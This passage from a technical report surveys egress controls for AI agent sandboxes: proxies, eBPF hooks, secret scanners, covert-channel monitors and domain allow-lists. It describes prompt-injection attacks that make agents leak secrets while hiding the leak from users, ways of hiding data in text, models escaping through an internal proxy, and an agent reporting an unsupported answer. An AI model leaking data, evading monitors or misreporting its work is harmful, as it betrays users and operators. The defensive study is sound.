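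**Cgroup hooks** run while the kernel still has a record of the process that made the request. *ProcRoute* (Sagayam, 2026) uses them to decide which programs on a laptop may reach a company's internal network through a VPN. An administrator places each application in a control group and lists the addresses, protocols and ports it may use. A refused program gets an immediate error, which is easier for an agent to interpret than dropped packets.

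Sagayam measured a median of 93 microseconds to open a connection between two machines with the check, 3.6 microseconds more than without it. The overhead stayed flat with up to 5,000 address ranges. The system blocked all 82 unauthorised attempts to reach the internal network, and it let none through by mistake in 1.2 million attempts while the policy was reloading. It leaves the public internet open, so an agent's allow-list would have to extend the same default deny to outside addresses.

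The hook checks a TCP connection only when it opens, so ProcRoute runs a background process that closes connections after an administrator revokes access. The administrator can set how often this process runs. The hook also misses packets that a process builds itself and sends through a raw socket. The sandbox should therefore withhold the privilege needed to open raw sockets, with a packet filter as a backstop.

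Control groups could help with the earlier problem that the kernel has no equivalent of a task. *AgentCgroup* (2026) observes that each of a coding agent's tool calls starts its own processes. A supervisor could put each call in a separate control group with its own permitted domains, so that approval to install a package didn't carry over to a later command. The supervisor would have to place the process in the group before the process opened a connection.

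An eBPF program on a cgroup hook cannot wait for a person's decision, but it can redirect the connection to a program that can. Connection escrow works this way, with a median hold of 4.3 milliseconds for automatic decisions. For a virtual machine, the cgroup hook would have to run in the guest's kernel, because the host's kernel has no record of the guest's individual processes. XDP or TC on the tap interface is safer for virtual machines.

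Linux calls **security module hooks** before sensitive operations, including opening files and connecting sockets, so one policy could deny a process both the .env file and an unapproved address. A hook refuses an operation by returning an error, and it cannot pause while a person decides. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) reports that eBPF policy checks on system calls take 61 to 295 nanoseconds, and that most of the time in file checks is spent finding the file's path. These figures are not for network connections, but they suggest that overhead is not an obstacle.

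*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines kernel rules with a supervisor in user space. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, and the supervisor handles decisions that depend on what happens at runtime, including some about network access. Sandlock needs no root privileges and adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. This division suits runtime approval better than a packet filter alone, because the supervisor is an ordinary program that can check a changing policy.

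**Forced proxies.** GitHub's gh-aw-firewall sends an agent's web traffic through Squid, a web proxy running in a separate container. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, Squid reads the host name from the SNI field, or from the Host header if the request is unencrypted, and blocks requests to hosts that are not on the job's list. By default, it doesn't decrypt the traffic.

Software inside the sandbox can ignore a proxy setting. As *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out, a model can also read and remove the environment variables that hold it, so the network has to enforce the route. gh-aw-firewall does this with iptables rules in the agent's container that send web traffic to the Squid proxy, and rules on the host that drop other outgoing traffic except DNS to chosen servers. The host's rules also cover containers that the agent starts. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a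 similar sandbox, where nftables rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that isn't going to the proxy.

This arrangement still uses a packet filter, but as with Docker's sandboxes, the filter needs only a few fixed rules, so XDP would add little. If Squid crashes, the agent loses web access. Traffic can leave unfiltered if someone with root on the host removes the rules, a risk GitHub accepts because it assumes the host is trustworthy.

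The proxy's main drawback is that it handles only web traffic. gh-aw-firewall blocks SSH, for example, so an agent that fetches code over SSH needs an extra rule. It also sends DNS queries to Google's public resolvers by default, so an operator would still need a DNS proxy to refuse unapproved names.

gh-aw-firewall reads its list when a job starts, but a proxy can support runtime approval, as those in Claude Code and OpenShell do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends that sandboxes normally have no outside access, and that any task needing the internet should go through an inspecting proxy that triggers an approval. A proxy does have to copy traffic through user space. GitHub calls the further cost of decryption slight but gives no figures, so an operator with heavy traffic would need to measure it.

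### Which workloads justify XDP

For a typical agent, the sandbox adds more delay than any of these kernel checks. *AgentBound* (2025) tested a sandbox for the servers that provide agents with tools. On Debian Linux, the sandbox added at most 400 milliseconds to a server's startup and an average of 0.29 milliseconds to each later operation. The table compares these figures with the others.

| Event | Time |
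|---|---|
| XDP program counts and passes one packet | 13.3 nanoseconds |
| ProcRoute checks one new connection | 3.6 microseconds |
| AgentBound's sandbox handles one operation on Debian | 0.29 milliseconds extra |
| AgentBound's sandbox starts a server on Debian | Up to 400 milliseconds extra |
| Agent makes a tool call | Often hundreds of milliseconds or more |
| Developer answers a prompt, in the earlier example | 20 seconds |

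Avoiding one unnecessary prompt would save more time than any choice of hook. In the 20 seconds the developer takes to answer, the simple XDP program could count and pass 1.5 billion packets, enough to upload about 2 terabytes.

Filtering takes little processor time even on a busy host. If 200 sandboxes each upload at 50 megabits per second, the total is 10 Gbps, or about 830,000 full-size packets a second. The filter would use about 12% of one processor core at 139 nanoseconds per packet, or about 1% at 13.3 nanoseconds, and a server that can run 200 sandboxes has dozens of cores.

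XDP is worth considering for virtual machines that send many small packets, because native mode saves real work at a tap interface. It may also suit hosts that must survive floods from hostile code, although a container will already have used processor time building each packet before XDP can drop it. XDP is also a good fit for clusters where agents move data at tens of gigabits per second and the operator is willing to redirect packets past the host's network stack, as Loophole Labs did.

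An ordinary coding agent does not need XDP. A forced proxy with a few nftables rules can identify host names and explain refusals, and the delay it adds will rarely matter compared with the time a tool call takes. If the agent needs protocols that the proxy cannot carry, the operator can add a TC filter that uses addresses from the DNS proxy. Because TC and XDP programs can share the same maps, the operator can move the check to XDP later if measurements of the sandbox's own traffic justify it.

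## Controls that read the content of outgoing traffic

If a developer approves docs.example.com and the agent uploads the project's .env file there, no rule about destinations will stop it, but a content-based control might. Such controls answer different questions and make different mistakes:

| Question | Control | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy permit this method and path? | Method and path rules | Blocking a harmless request that happens to use a forbidden method |
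| Does the request contain a known secret? | Secret matching | Missing a secret in encoded form |
| Does the request look like a leak? | Classifier | Raising false alarms |
| Could ordinary-looking output carry hidden data? | Covert-channel monitor | Altering text that should stay as it is |

All controls that inspect the content of outgoing traffic need it in unencrypted form. An operator can get this by decrypting the traffic at a proxy or by reading it inside the sandbox before it is encrypted.

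### TLS termination

A proxy that terminates TLS replaces the client's single encrypted connection with two. Suppose the agent requests a page from docs.example.com:

1. The sandbox's network routes the connection to the proxy, which reads the site's name from the ClientHello.
2. The proxy creates a certificate for docs.example.com and signs it with the key of its own certificate authority (CA).
3. The client finds that CA on its list of trusted ones, accepts the certificate and sends its encrypted request to the proxy.
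4. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the policy.
5. If the request passes, the proxy sends it to the real site over a second TLS connection.

Step 3 works only if programs in the sandbox already trust the CA. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices*, OpenShell creates a new CA for each sandbox at startup and sets environment variables that tell curl, Node.js and Python's requests library to trust it. Cloudflare's sandbox service takes a similar approach with outbound Workers, which pass each web request through the customer's code outside the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) explains that each sandbox gets its own CA, whose private key never leaves a separate helper process.

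Anyone who obtains the CA's private key can impersonate any website to programs that trust that CA. If each sandbox has its own short-lived key, a theft exposes only that sandbox, rather than every agent in the fleet as a shared key would.

The proxy also handles every request in plain text. Freestyle, another sandbox provider, warns that inspection gives the inspecting machine access to credentials, cookies and request bodies. If the proxy logs full requests, the log will contain those secrets too, so it is better to record only the method, path and verdict. The proxy must also check the real site's certificate, because the client no longer receives it.

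Some programs don't work through such a proxy. A program with its own list of CAs needs separate configuration, according to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*. A program that pins a certificate accepts only one its developers chose in advance, so it rejects the proxy's certificate even if the rest of the sandbox trusts it. Some services require a certificate from the client, which the proxy cannot present without the client's private key. OpenShell lets operators relay such connections without reading them. Only an ordinary allow-list entry then controls these connections, so such exceptions should be rare.

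An agent may also misread a certificate error and turn off certificate checks. The proxy can still read the traffic, but the change could leave the project insecure if the agent saves it in a configuration file.

The packet filter is still necessary, because programs can ignore a proxy setting. OpenShell connects each sandbox to the host through a veth pair, with the proxy listening at the host end, so the sandbox can reach only the proxy. Cloudflare's outbound Workers read only web traffic on ports 80 and 443, and the operator has to turn off general internet access to block the other ports. The operator should also block QUIC, as in Freestyle's guide.

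eBPF does not replace the proxy. Cilium does much of its filtering in the kernel, but when it has to read encrypted requests, it passes TLS secrets to Envoy, a user-space proxy.

### Method and path rules

Once a proxy can read requests, the simplest check is whether the policy permits the method and path. A read-only rule like those NVIDIA offers in OpenShell would normally stop the .env upload without having to recognise the file. NVIDIA also applies such rules in NemoClaw, its software for running assistants built on the open-source agent OpenClaw. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent* describes a NemoClaw policy that denies everything by default and limits each permission by host, port, program, method and path.

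Two of OpenShell's defaults can make these rules ineffective. First, the proxy decrypts TLS by default, but it checks individual requests only if the operator has marked the destination as a type of web service it can inspect. For other destinations, it checks only the host, port and program, then relays the traffic without inspecting its content. Second, the default audit mode logs requests that break a rule but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting in audit mode to see whether the rules fit the agent's normal traffic, then switching to enforcement.

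A GET-only rule also breaks some harmless software, such as Git, which uses POST to download a repository over HTTPS. Downloads go to a path ending in git-upload-pack (named from the server's perspective), and pushes go to one ending in git-receive-pack. A rule that covers both method and path can allow the download and block the push, which a list of domains cannot do.

Cloudflare's customers write their rules as code. One example in Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) logs and refuses every request except GET. Customers can also change a rule while the sandbox is running, for example to allow access to github.com and npmjs.org while it installs packages and then block all web access. The change applies to connections that are already open, so an agent can't keep using one under the old rule.

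Even a permitted GET request can carry data in its URL, so some operators will want to limit the parameters. NVIDIA shows a download rule in which one parameter must begin with "skill-", followed by any text, and another must name version 1 or 2. If the operator instead listed 64 permitted values for the first parameter, it could convey at most 6 bits per request (2⁶ = 64). Rules like this don't cover request headers, so a strict proxy would also remove any header the service doesn't need.

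### Searching for known secrets

When the agent must be able to upload to a destination, the control has to examine what the agent sends there. The most direct way is to search each request for secrets. The proxy can check for keys from a list of the project's own, or for the distinctive key formats that many providers use. An exact match on a long random key is almost never a false alarm, because a string of, say, 40 random characters is very unlikely to appear again by chance.

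Exact matching fails if the data changes even slightly. In Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, the word "password" becomes cGFzc3dvcmQ=, so a search for "password" will not find it. The control can decode common formats before searching, but it cannot decode every possible format.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for secrets and limits how much hidden data outgoing text could carry. The monitor blocks recognisable credentials and looks for sensitive values that it tagged when they entered the system. It also measures entropy, roughly how random a piece of text looks, and estimates how much hidden data the text could hold. For example, a Base64 string of n characters can hold at most 6n bits. The monitor deducts this estimate from the destination's allowance, which refills at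 a set rate.

Suppose the allowance is 1,000 bits and refills over an hour. A 2 KB .env file contains about 16,000 bits, so the monitor would stop the upload at once, even if the agent encoded the file in an unfamiliar way. But a Git commit ID has 40 characters of four bits each, or 160 bits, so a coding agent that mentioned seven commits in quick succession would also exceed the allowance. According to Metere, attachments and random identifiers can cause false alarms, so the entropy scanner only logs its findings at first.

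### Reading requests before encryption

Connection escrow, which holds each new connection until a verifier approves it, has an experimental extension that reads requests without terminating TLS. Gopalakrishna calls it a content gate. It uses a uprobe, an eBPF hook on a function in an ordinary program, and attaches it to the function through which the agent's TLS library receives data to encrypt. For each write:

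1. The program passes its request to the TLS library.
2. The eBPF program copies up to 16 KB of the readable text and notes which connection it belongs to.
3. The library encrypts the request and sends it, and the interceptor outside the sandbox holds the encrypted data.
4. A classifier scores the readable copy.
5. The interceptor forwards the encrypted data if the score is acceptable and resets the connection if not.

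If no readable copy arrives in time, the interceptor denies the request. The interceptor has no decryption key, and the agent receives the real site's certificate, so programs that pin certificates should work normally.

Gopalakrishna tested the gate with three agents that encrypt their traffic in different ways: a Python program using the system's shared OpenSSL library, a C program with OpenSSL built in, and a Go program using Go's own TLS code. Each agent used one connection to send a harmless GET request and then a POST request containing something like a payment card number. An early version of the gate checked only the start of each connection, and the server received both requests from all three agents. The version that checks every write let the GET through and blocked the POST each time.

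The test does not measure how well the gate detects leaks. The gate's classifier is a placeholder, a logistic regression that adds up warning signs such as sensitive keywords, card-like numbers and methods that change data. It scored the GET 0.001 and the POST 0.999, but the POST had all of these warning signs. Gopalakrishna ran the test over loopback with TLS 1.2. The gate also reads only the first 16 KB of each write, so it could miss a secret further into a large upload. Its classifier would need a decoder to read HTTP/2's compressed headers.

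A more basic limit, which Gopalakrishna states clearly, is that the gate protects an honest agent from hostile input but does not contain hostile code. Code that controls the process also controls the memory the probe reads, so it can influence what the classifier receives. The hold on each connection still applies to hostile code, because that check runs in the kernel. A proxy that terminates TLS is more robust here because it reads the data that actually leaves. But if the code encrypts the file before putting it in the request, the proxy cannot read the file either, and the operator has to rely on rules about methods, sizes and destinations.

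### Classifying DNS queries

DNS queries are usually unencrypted, so a classifier can read them. The classifier is mainly useful where the operator permits a wildcard, because a DNS proxy with an exact allow-list already refuses every unapproved name.

*Distributed, Linux Kernel Integrated Security Framework* (Parasnis, 2025) describes a system that inspects outgoing DNS queries. It was developed as a master's project at the University of Washington and released through the Black Hat security conference. An eBPF program on the TC hook checks each query's length, record type and number of labels (the parts between the dots). It passes ordinary queries, drops those that exceed fixed limits, and sends suspicious ones to a small neural network in user space. The neural network scores the queried name using eight features, including its entropy, the number of digits and the length of the longest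 label. If the score is too high, the system drops the query and can kill the process that sent it.

The dataset contained 3.8 million names, half of them malicious, and Parasnis set aside 15% of it to test the network. In that test, 99.59% of the network's alarms were correct (its precision), and it caught about 99.9% of the malicious names (its recall). The full system also stopped several well-known tools for sending data over DNS, with an average response time of 316 microseconds. However, Parasnis had used the same tools to generate some of the training data, so these results don't show how well the system would handle an unfamiliar encoding.

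In performance tests on a single machine, the system handled ordinary queries without losing packets, but its neural network could process only about 430 to 520 queries a second, with delays of up to 750 milliseconds. That is enough for a single agent, and queries for the million most popular domains skip the neural network. In a faster, passive mode, the system inspects copies of the queries and lets the originals through, so some data leaves before it kills the process.

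Parasnis's system can't read encrypted DNS. A default-deny allow-list covers most of that gap by blocking connections to outside resolvers that nobody has approved.

### False alarms when leaks are rare

Half of the names in Parasnis's dataset were malicious, but nearly all of an agent's real requests are harmless. This difference matters because the number of false alarms depends on the number of harmless requests.

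As an illustration, suppose a company's agents make one million requests, ten of which are leaks. The classifier detects 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000.

Only about 1% of the alarms are real, even though the classifier labels 99.9% of requests correctly. The assumed false-alarm rate is also fairly optimistic. In Anthropic's evaluation, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, a rate that would produce 4,000 false alarms here.

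Parasnis's precision would also fall if malicious queries were rare. The reported 99.59% on balanced data implies that the network wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless names. If one query in 10,000 were malicious, a million queries would produce about 100 true alarms and 4,100 false ones, a precision of about 2.4%. The list of popular domains would avoid some of those false alarms, but Parasnis gives no rate for real traffic.

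How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. If a person spends 20 seconds on each, 1,000 false alarms take more than five hours, and the reviewer will probably start approving requests out of habit well before the end. If the proxy refuses the request, one harmless request in 1,000 fails, and the agent can often find another way to do its task. Killing the process is harder to justify, because each false alarm could destroy the agent's unfinished work.

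The most effective remedy is to check fewer requests. Suppose the allow-list blocks unknown sites and read-only rules cover the package registries and documentation, so that only a few destinations accept uploads. If all ten leaks go to those destinations, the classifier can ignore the rest of the traffic:

| Requests checked | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
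| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but it becomes much more useful when destination and method rules reduce the traffic it has to check. This holds only if the rules prevent leaks in the traffic it no longer checks. The classifier would not examine a leak that got through a read-only rule, for example in the URL of a GET request.

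### Hidden data in ordinary output

A message can carry hidden data without containing a recognisable secret. An agent could hide data in invisible characters, look-alike letters from another alphabet, the number of spaces between words, or the choice between two synonyms. Security researchers call these methods covert channels. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, designed the monitor mainly to address these channels.

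The best methods of hiding data in text are undetectable in principle, so Metere mostly tries to remove the places where data could be hidden. The monitor passes each outgoing message through ten stages, including the secret matching and entropy scanning described above. Several stages rewrite the text. One strips invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters, another reduces synonyms to a single standard choice, and an optional one has a language model rephrase the whole message. Other stages limit how often the agent can send messages and control their timing. If an enforcing stage crashes, the monitor blocks the message.

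To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them afterwards. The measure is mutual information, the amount that the recovered bit Y reveals about the hidden bit X:

```
I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log2( p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )
```

For random bits, the result is 1 if the receiver always recovers the bit and 0 if the receiver can only guess. A receiver who is right 75% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, gets about 0.19 bits from each hidden bit.

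With every stage enforcing, the monitor reduced the capacity of all the tested text channels by 100%. With the default settings, the average reduction was 60.2%, because the monitor closed some channels completely and left the others fully open. It closed the channels that used invisible characters, look-alike letters or the order of data fields. It flagged every attempt to use whitespace, punctuation, synonyms or Base64 but left those channels open, because the relevant stages only log their findings by default. Base64 is among the likelier ways for a misled agent to send a file, so an operator should not rely on the default settings to stop it.

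Metere ran 20 trials for each channel and setting, so the 100% result applies only to those encoding programs, and a new method of hiding data might survive. The benchmark measures how much hidden data gets through, but not how often the monitor damages ordinary messages. Metere considers removing invisible characters harmless, but Persian spelling uses one of them, and some emoji depend on another. Enforcing the whitespace stage could break Python code, where indentation has meaning. Metere keeps this stage in logging mode at first, partly because it could rewrite code blocks and tables.

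The monitor runs where the agent's software sends messages, so it suits an assistant that writes emails or chat messages better than a coding agent. If a coding agent runs curl, the command opens its own connection, so the data never passes through the monitor.

Images and audio can hide far more data than text. For images, Metere's monitor reduces the precision of each colour, which destroys data hidden in tiny colour differences. It cannot remove the information in an image's overall brightness without ruining the picture, so it rounds the brightness to one of eight levels, which leaves at most 3 bits per image. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take 86 images. The monitor exempts images and audio that carry a valid signature from an approved program, so a hijacked program that can still sign its output could send data unaltered.

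Metere accepts that no monitor can reduce the leak to zero, since an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The aim is to make leaks too slow to be useful.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

All these controls have less to catch if the sandbox contains fewer secrets. With credential injection, the agent sends a request without a token, and the proxy adds the token before forwarding the request to the service. In Cloudflare's example, the customer's code attaches a token to every request for github.com. The sandbox never holds the token, so the agent cannot leak it in any form. This protection doesn't rely on a classifier, which could be fooled or raise false alarms that someone has to review. If the proxy also adds the project's other keys, the project's .env file contains only placeholders, and uploading it reveals little.

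Cloudflare compares token injection with two common alternatives. An ordinary token in an environment variable is simple, but a compromised agent can send it anywhere the network allows. A short-lived identity token limits the damage, but many services don't accept one. Injection works with ordinary tokens, and the operator can replace them without changing anything in the sandbox. The proxy can also choose a token based on which sandbox made the request, so that each agent has only the permissions it needs. OpenShell similarly adds the key for the agent's own language model outside the sandbox.

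A misled agent can still use a credential that it cannot read. If the token allows changes to a repository, an injected prompt could make the agent push harmful code. The operator should therefore give the token narrow permissions and also restrict requests by method and path.

The proxy should attach the token only to requests for one exact host, because a wildcard might match a server that someone else controls. It should also replace any credential that the agent supplies. Otherwise, an injected instruction could include an attacker's token, and the agent's upload would go to the attacker's account on an approved site.

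The proxy can't inject secrets into connections that it relays without decrypting. Injection also protects only secrets that the agent can use without reading them. A coding agent has to read the source code, and an agent that answers customers has to read their records, so this data has to be in the sandbox, where a misled agent can send it out.

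## Which leaks allow-lists stop and which need other controls

For data that has to stay in the sandbox, the argument for a domain allow-list has five premises:

1. All of the agent's traffic passes through the filter.
2. Each address the filter permits stands for the approved name.
3. Whoever receives data there is trustworthy.
4. The approved service does not pass the data on.
5. The approval was sound.

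If all five premises hold, the agent cannot send data to anyone who shouldn't have it. The operator can do something about failures such as traffic leaving through an interface without a filter, unrelated sites sharing an address, and developers approving requests out of habit. The premises about the recipient and the approved service are harder to ensure because they depend on what happens on someone else's servers.

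### A test with an unlisted domain

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an allow-list under conditions where the premises held. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and had a tool for making web requests. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The agent's software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also contained a secret. The page included an instruction, presented as a routine connectivity check, to send the secret to another server. The researchers ran that server and counted the requests it received.

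The 480 runs differed in where the instruction appeared, whether the page came through a redirect, and whether the agent was told to send the secret whole or in four pieces. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, its answer to the user gave no sign of the leak. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that server.

The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs each, against a version of the attack that had always worked:

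| Defence | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| System prompt that says to ignore instructions in web content | 0.667 |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 1.000 |
| Both prompt-level defences | 0.567 |
| Domain allow-list | 0.000 |

With the allow-list in place, the agent still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt.

That zero was almost certain in advance, because Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was clearly off the list and ordinary code compared each request with the list. It also depends much less on the model than the results for prompt-level defences do. The contrast with those defences is more informative, although the 0.567 applies to one small model with the secret in plain view. A newer model might do much better. Lan and colleagues suspect that some would do worse, because a model that follows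 instructions more reliably may also follow injected ones more reliably, but they did not test this.

The experiment also tested two content filters, one for words such as "password" and one for random-looking text. Neither let a leak through, but the agent attempted a leak in only 23% of runs with the first filter and in none with the second. Such filters act only after the agent has made a request, so it is unclear why attempts were so rare. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking text because of the monitoring, but the way the test recorded attempts seems at least as likely an explanation.

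Lan and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt may evade these defences with other encodings or channels. They also expect allow-lists to be less reliable in practice than in their test, because an attacker can compromise a legitimate site or use a trusted site that redirects elsewhere.

The test used a fixed list, but with runtime approval the developer would have had to decide during the run whether to allow the attacker's domain. Lan and colleagues doubt that users can recognise a malicious request when it looks like a connectivity check, and a real attacker would choose a more plausible domain name than the test's evil-collector.net.

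### Trusted domains and safe destinations

A domain is trusted if a reputable organisation runs it, but it is a safe destination only if no stranger can receive what the agent sends there. For example, github.com is trusted but not safe, because anyone can open an account and publish a repository there.

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), guidance from a security vendor, goes through several domains that developers often approve. The table adds a narrower permission for each type:

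| Type of service | Why an agent needs it | Who else could receive data | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry, such as registry.npmjs.org | To install packages | Anyone with a free account | Downloads only |
| Code host, such as github.com | To fetch and push code | Anyone with an account | The organisation's own repositories |
| Document suite, such as docs.google.com | To read company documents | Anyone who creates a form there | The documents the task needs |
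| Cloud wildcard, such as *.amazonaws.com | To reach one storage bucket | Any customer of the provider | That bucket's exact host name |

A domain list can enforce only the last of these narrower permissions. Many cloud providers put the customer's name in the host name, so an exact entry can distinguish the operator's bucket from a stranger's. GitHub puts the account name in the path, which TLS encrypts, so only a control that reads requests can tell one account from another. A read-only rule would help with the package registry but not fully with the document suite, where the operator also needs a rule about paths because some online forms accept answers in the URL of a GET request.

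Before approving a domain, PromptArmor would ask four questions:

- Does the service give its users addresses of their own that they can monitor?
- Does it have an API that would accept an upload made with an attacker's key?
- Could the agent submit content to a location on the service that an attacker controls?
- Does the domain itself belong to someone without an established reputation?

The documentation site docs.example.com also accepts bug reports with attachments. If the reports are public, a stranger can read whatever the agent attaches, so the site is not a safe destination under the third question. If only the maintainers can read them, the .env file still reaches people who shouldn't have it, though they probably didn't write the injected instruction.

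PromptArmor has a commercial interest in stressing these risks, but its central point is easy to verify, since anyone can open an account on most of these services. Anthropic makes a similar point in its documentation for Claude Code. The tool's built-in network filter does not inspect traffic, and users are responsible for approving only domains they trust. Users who need inspection can use a custom proxy instead. In a comparison of sandbox types, Anthropic also warns that any sandbox with network access "can still leak data the agent can read".

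If the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider receives the agent's prompts and the files the agent reads, however strict the allow-list is. The operator has to decide whether that is acceptable when choosing a provider, or run a model on its own machines.

Attacks can also come through approved sites. PromptArmor points out that an attacker can publish further instructions on a code host, and an agent with access to that host can read them. An allow-list limits which sites can supply such text, but it doesn't make text on approved sites safe.

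### Approved services that pass data on

Some approved services contact other sites themselves. They may fetch web pages for their users, deliver messages or copy packages from a public registry. The agent's filter checks the agent's connection to the service, but not the connections the service makes from its own machines. If the agent can influence those connections, its data can reach sites that aren't on the list.

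A packet filter handles most redirects. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that a link can start on a trusted domain and forward the visitor to another, so checking only the first domain is not enough. But when a redirect sends the agent's own client to a new site, the client has to look up the new name and open another connection, and the DNS proxy and packet filter check both. They can't check anything if the approved service fetches the second page itself, because no packet for the second site leaves the sandbox.

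A service inside the operator's own network can also give an agent access to hosts outside that network. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models under evaluation had reached the open internet through an internal package proxy, the only network service they were permitted to use.

An operator who runs such a service can give it its own allow-list. A package proxy needs to reach the registries it copies from and very little else, so a default-deny rule on its outgoing traffic would limit what an agent could do through it. The operator can't do this for a service that another company runs, and must either permit only the methods and paths the task requires or leave the service off the agent's allow-list.

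An agent can also stay inside its sandbox but change files that trusted software outside it later acts on. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) describes such attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. For example, a misled agent might edit a build script, and the company's build server might then run it with much wider network access. The agent's allow-list doesn't apply to that server. The operator can require a person to review such changes before the server runs them, and can apply egress rules to the server as well. InfoQ also advises that sensitive services should authenticate every request, even when it comes from a trusted development environment.

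### What a fixed list costs

A shorter allow-list leaves fewer places for data to go, but it also prevents some legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under three security policies. The strictest policy sent all network traffic through a proxy with a fixed list of 205 domains. The list was adapted from the default for the web version of Claude Code, with no domains added for particular tasks.

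The same policy also made system folders read-only and removed root privileges, so its overall effect on success was not necessarily due to the network rule alone. The researchers isolated part of the network rule's effect by examining the reference solution that comes with each task. Of the 89 solutions, 36 needed network access. Those 36 used 30 different domains, nine of which were on the allow-list.

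The network rule alone made one task impossible because the task needed a particular file from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and no permitted site had a copy. In six other tasks, the network rule alone broke the reference solution, but the researchers found another solution that complied with the allow-list. Two of those six tasks didn't need the network at all. In 11 more tasks, the network rule and the other restrictions together broke the reference solution, and the researchers again found alternatives.

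On this evidence, the list prevented very little that a skilled and patient person could do, but the agents had a harder time. Under the strictest policy, 500 of the 2,051 trials with complete records included at least one refused connection, and those trials averaged 10.5 refusals each. In most trials of one task, the agent tried to download a statistics package from CRAN, the main archive for the R language, and the proxy refused the connection. The agents then tried one mirror after another before finding the package in a permitted Ubuntu archive. Davidovich and colleagues do not report the time or money spent on such detours separately from the time or money spent because of the other restrictions.

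Runtime approval would probably recover some of this work. The agents in the benchmark received an error with no explanation and had nobody to ask. A developer could have approved Hugging Face, which would have made the impossible task possible again, or CRAN, which would have spared the agents the search for a mirror. But developers would have to answer more prompts. About a quarter of the trials would have produced at least one prompt, and a trial would have produced several if the agent tried several mirrors.

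A blocked request can also lead an agent to give an unsupported answer. In one trial of the Hugging Face task, the proxy blocked the download and the agent submitted the expected number without doing the calculation. Davidovich and colleagues think it may have memorised the answer. A developer who received such a result in real work would want to know that the agent never obtained the data.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions, not their "effectiveness as security". Their list includes github.com, registry.npmjs.org and *.amazonaws.com, all of which PromptArmor cautions about. The benchmark has six alternative solutions for tasks that only the network rule had broken, and four of them still download files using GitHub or Amazon's storage service. Removing these domains would close several routes for leaking data but would presumably make more tasks impossible.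 A rule that permitted downloads and blocked uploads would keep most of the benefit, provided the operator was willing to decrypt the traffic.

### Limits on volume

An operator can also limit how much data leaves without reading it. The packet filter can add each packet's payload length to a counter in a BPF map and drop packets once the sandbox exceeds its allowance. TCP responds to the losses by sending more slowly.

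Volume limits protect large collections such as customer databases but do almost nothing for credentials. At 10 kB per second, a terabyte would take about three years to send. A 10 MB archive would take about 17 minutes, which might be long enough for someone to notice and revoke the approval. But a 32-byte key or the project's 2 kB .env file would be sent in less than a second.

The limit has to cover all the operator's sandboxes together as well as each one separately. If 200 sandboxes each send 10 kB per second, together they can send a terabyte in less than six days.

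It is hard to set one speed limit for all legitimate traffic. A long conversation with a hosted model can reach 400 kB, and the agent may resend most of it at every step. At 10 kB per second, each step would begin with a 40-second wait. The model's provider therefore needs a separate, larger allowance, while a documentation site needs very little. For destinations that accept occasional large uploads, a quota for each job may work better than a speed limit. A 100 MB push to a code host would take almost three hours at 10 kB per second, but a 150 MB quota would let it finish at full speed and then block a second push of the same size.

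Lan and colleagues recommend a rate limit for each session and checks that compare several requests, to detect a secret sent in pieces. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes limits on actions as well as spending, with an automatic stop when an agent exceeds them. Limiting actions helps against a runaway agent, but an agent can leak a key in a single request.

### Four leaks compared

The table shows how each control would handle four leaks, assuming that the filter checks every packet and that an approval covers only the intended site.

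| Leak | Domain allow-list | Content-based control | Volume limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret sent to an unknown domain | Stops it | Stops it if the control recognises the secret | No effect |
| A readable secret sent to a stranger's account on an approved domain | No effect | Probably stops it | No effect |
| An encoded secret sent to the same account | No effect | May miss it | No effect |
| Bulk data | Stops it if the domain is unknown | Depends on the data | Slows it, or stops most of it with a quota |

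An encoded secret sent to an approved domain is the hardest case, because the amount of data is tiny and a search for the secret finds nothing. The most dependable controls are those that don't need to recognise the secret, such as credential injection or a rule that permits uploads only to the organisation's own repositories.

An allow-list is enough to stop bulk data from being sent to an unknown domain. Transfers to an approved domain need another control. A quota caps how much data can be sent, while a content-based control may detect customer records but miss a compressed copy of them.

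### What each control does best

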